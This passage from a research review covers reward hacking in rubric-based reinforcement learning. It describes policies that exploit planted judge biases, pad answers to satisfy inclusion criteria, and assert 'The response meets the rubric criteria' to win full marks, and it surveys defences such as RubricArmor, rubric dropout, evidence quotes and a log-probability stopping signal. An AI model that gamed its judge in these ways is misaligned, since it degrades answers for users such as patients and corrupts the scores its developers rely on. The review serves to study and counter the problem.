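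A real judge has many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to see when a policy starts exploiting one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted weaknesses in a judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 to its normal score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, a set format or self-praise. A policy with 4 billion parameters learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs.

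On a set of instruction-following tasks, the policy began exploiting the preferred words at about step 116 but self-praise only at about step 478. Early in training, the preferred words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, so ordinary training would have encouraged them from the start. Self-praise had appeared less often in good answers. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a policy first finds the biases that look most like quality. Self-praise was still harmful, even though the policy found it later. Training on medical conversations without a bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

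### What the rubric leaves out

To test for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when they judged without it.

When they judged without the rubric, the panel models also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

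| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The answers had become nearly three times as long, growing from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The rubrics probably explain much of this. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify about 13,000 criteria, and found that 90.2 percent of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6 percent was on criteria that reward it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to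 49.6 percent. Safety disclaimers, which fit almost any medical answer, rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent.

The faults listed in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics made no difference to training, possibly because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than everything that could be wrong with it.

Factual correctness ratings fell, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. As the policy met more inclusion criteria on a prompt, its answers made more claims, including more false ones. The rating scale counted errors, giving an answer with one or two mistakes a 5 and one with three or four a 3, so a longer answer would get a lower rating even if its sentences were as reliable as before. A patient who reads the whole answer still encounters more false statements.

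Two comparisons are consistent with the explanation that unbalanced rubrics caused the decline. HealthBench gives 22.5 percent of its weight to correctness and to avoiding unwanted content, and on its prompts the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The overall rating also fell less after training with the strong judge than with the weak one, by about 1 point instead of 2.3 in medicine and by 0.3 instead of 1.7 in science. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

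### Is the panel right?

The obvious objection to all this is that the panel consists of language models too, and could share the training judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts, who had decided about 3,200 times in each subject whether an answer met a criterion. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal importance to recognising passes and recognising failures:

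| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Panel models | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The panel models agreed with the experts about as well as experts agree with one another on similar tests. However, older GPT-4 models wrote the answers in this check, so the result doesn't show how well the panel grades answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge.

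The strong judge matched the experts as well as the panel did, so when the judge and the panel disagree, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right. This is another reason to doubt that the strong judge's 15–21 percent figure measures exploitation. There is much better evidence that the policy exploited the weak judge. The weak judge agreed with the experts less often, its disagreement with the panel grew as training continued, and the policy it trained eventually got worse on HealthBench.

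RAND, an American research institute, found that model graders using rubrics had average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points. The best grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, using a tiny fraction of the time and money. These errors partly cancel out over hundreds of answers, unless most of them are in the same direction.

The result about omissions has less support from human judgement, because the experts checked whether answers met particular criteria, not which answer was better overall. The instructions for judging without a rubric also favoured the original model. They told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which is a sensible standard for medical advice but is close to the researchers' conclusion. When the researchers counted the three models' votes separately, each model chose the original on 68 to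 73 percent of prompts, but all three were given the same instructions. A blind comparison by doctors would be much stronger evidence.

### Judges that prefer machine-written text

Judging without a rubric has its own problems. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists known biases of model judges, which may favour an answer because of its position or length, or because they wrote it. They also struggle to judge answers to questions they can't answer themselves. A study Meta published in September 2026 suggests they also favour machine-written prose.

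According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on the study, Meta's researchers removed one section from a published computer-science paper, such as the introduction or the conclusion, and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. A model judge then compared the replacement with the expert's original, seeing the two in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge. The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the machine-written section scored higher every time.

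Meta found that its first rubrics penalised experts for deliberate omissions and rewarded breadth and fluent prose. This resembles the imbalance in the medical rubrics. An introduction that mentions every result in the paper would meet more criteria than one that concentrates on the main idea, though many readers would prefer the second.

These percentages show a fault in the judges only if the experts' sections were better, which Meta's comparison assumes. *LitReview Arena* (2026) provides relevant evidence from literature reviews. Experts ranked the human-written drafts first, while a model judge gave those drafts an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. With a gap that large, the judge would almost never choose a human draft over one of GPT-5.2's. The judge agreed moderately well with experts about which drafts covered the expected papers, but it was much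 worse at telling sound analysis from plausible mistakes.

*Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, 2025) describes an experiment that seems to show the opposite. Researchers asked 556 people and several language models which of two texts better captured a given style, and sometimes swapped the labels identifying the author as human or AI. Both groups favoured texts labelled as human, and the models' bias was 2.5 times as strong as people's. The two findings are compatible, because a judge can favour texts labelled as human and still prefer the way machines write.

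Meta researchers use expert writing to correct the rubrics, as part of a wider project on AI agents that do research with people (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Autoresearch*). They collect expert passages and machine-written alternatives, then revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert passages score higher. They train a policy on the resulting rubrics and repeat the process with the policy's improved writing.

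In a preliminary check with 52 sections from 13 papers, the experts went from trailing by an average of 4.2 points to leading by 2.76 on the held-out validation papers over seven rounds of revision. Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 paper sections. The trained model scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics, compared with 10 for the experts' writing.

The human evidence consists of 38 ratings. The researchers preferred the trained policy to the untrained one in 16 of 18 blind comparisons based on their own papers, and readers preferred it in 19 of 20 comparisons of stories. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the people who rated the papers had also designed the method. The ratings also compare the trained policy with the untrained version, not with experts. The method did poorly on Wikipedia articles, where the trained policy scored 4.0 out of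 10 and GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, nevertheless claimed on social media that they had "solved the AI slop problem".

### Repairing rubrics before training

Meta's method needs a supply of expert writing for each kind of task. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to look for gaps in a rubric. In one of its examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the name of the city, so an answer that says Paris but adds that Paris is in Asia gets full marks.

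Their system, RubricArmor, works on one prompt at a time:

1. An attacker writes an answer that is meant to meet every criterion despite a serious fault.
2. A judge applies the rubric. If the answer gets full marks, a separate quality judge checks that the fault is real and serious.
3. A repair agent changes the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are still there.

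The process runs for up to seven rounds. For the warfarin question, an attacker might write the answer that tells the patient to skip doses, and the repair agent would then add a criterion against it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. Average accuracy in identifying the better answer was 77.09 percent, compared with 73.97 percent for the best competing method and 70.11 percent for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt. When the attacker's goal was no longer to beat the rubric, accuracy fell to 72.80 percent, so most of the benefit came from the deliberate attacks. In reinforcement learning, the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 tests.

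RubricArmor can add missing criteria, which a stronger judge cannot do. But the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as the attacker, the quality judge and the repair agent. If it hasn't learned that skipping warfarin is dangerous, it won't confirm the fault, and the gap in the rubric will remain. A policy may also find ways to exploit the rubric during training that the attacker never tried.

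### Changing the criteria at every step

Many rubrics contain general criteria, such as "well organised", that recur across thousands of prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary could satisfy this criterion every time, whatever the summary's content. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the reward for such habits by ignoring a random 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. The judge still grades the full rubric in one pass, and the method adds almost no computation.

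The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as a trusted judge. They tested the policies on questions from outside the training data. For the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, the trusted judge's scores were:

| Test and method | Highest score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
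| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria reduced the policy's decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Using the full rubric and stopping at the peak would have produced a much better policy than dropping half the criteria and training for too long. In medicine, dropping half the criteria did not help the smallest policy, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

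Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates, because the remaining copies can still reward the same habit. If three criteria are almost the same and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the trusted judge's score. Neither version can make up for missing criteria, since both only select from those already written.

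### Asking for evidence

Some policies learn to tell the judge that they have met the rubric. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on science questions, first by having it imitate a stronger model that could see the rubrics, and then with reinforcement learning. One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The judge gave full marks to a response in which the policy described the derivation it was supposed to give, claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and ended, "The response meets the rubric criteria."

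By step 600, a search for key phrases flagged 75.2 percent of the policy's answers for claims of this kind. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and told it to give no credit for such claims alone. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A different first stage, in which the stronger model guided the policy token by token through the policy's own answers, largely prevented the problem. The search then flagged only 1.7 percent of answers, and regrading lowered the score from 0.894 to 0.889.

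When evaluating finished policies for their final results, Wang, Shi and colleagues also required the judge to quote the part of the answer that met each content criterion, and checked that the quotation appeared there. This should catch many cases in which a judge credits something the answer never said. It would not catch false statements, since a judge can quote those too. A judge could also accept a quotation that doesn't meet the criterion, such as "can interact with warfarin" for a warning about bleeding. Because the policies were already trained, the results don't show whether a policy would find a way round the requirement during training.

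### Knowing when to stop

None of these methods stops exploitation completely, so developers still need to know when training has begun to do harm, but consulting a panel of leading models at every check is expensive. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that searches the training logs for the point where exploitation begins. The biases they planted provide known starting points for testing the agent.

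Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then measure how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric.

If the averages are −1.0 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

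In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run. With the weak judge, the gap levelled off or widened again in the middle of training, which would have been a signal to stop training. The benefit of following the gap was modest, though. In medical runs with three policy sizes, stopping when the training reward peaked would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 percent of the panel's score, compared with at most 0.13 percent when following the gap.

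The gap measures progress towards answers that meet the rubric, so it misses whatever the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the last check, but when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model to the run's final policy.
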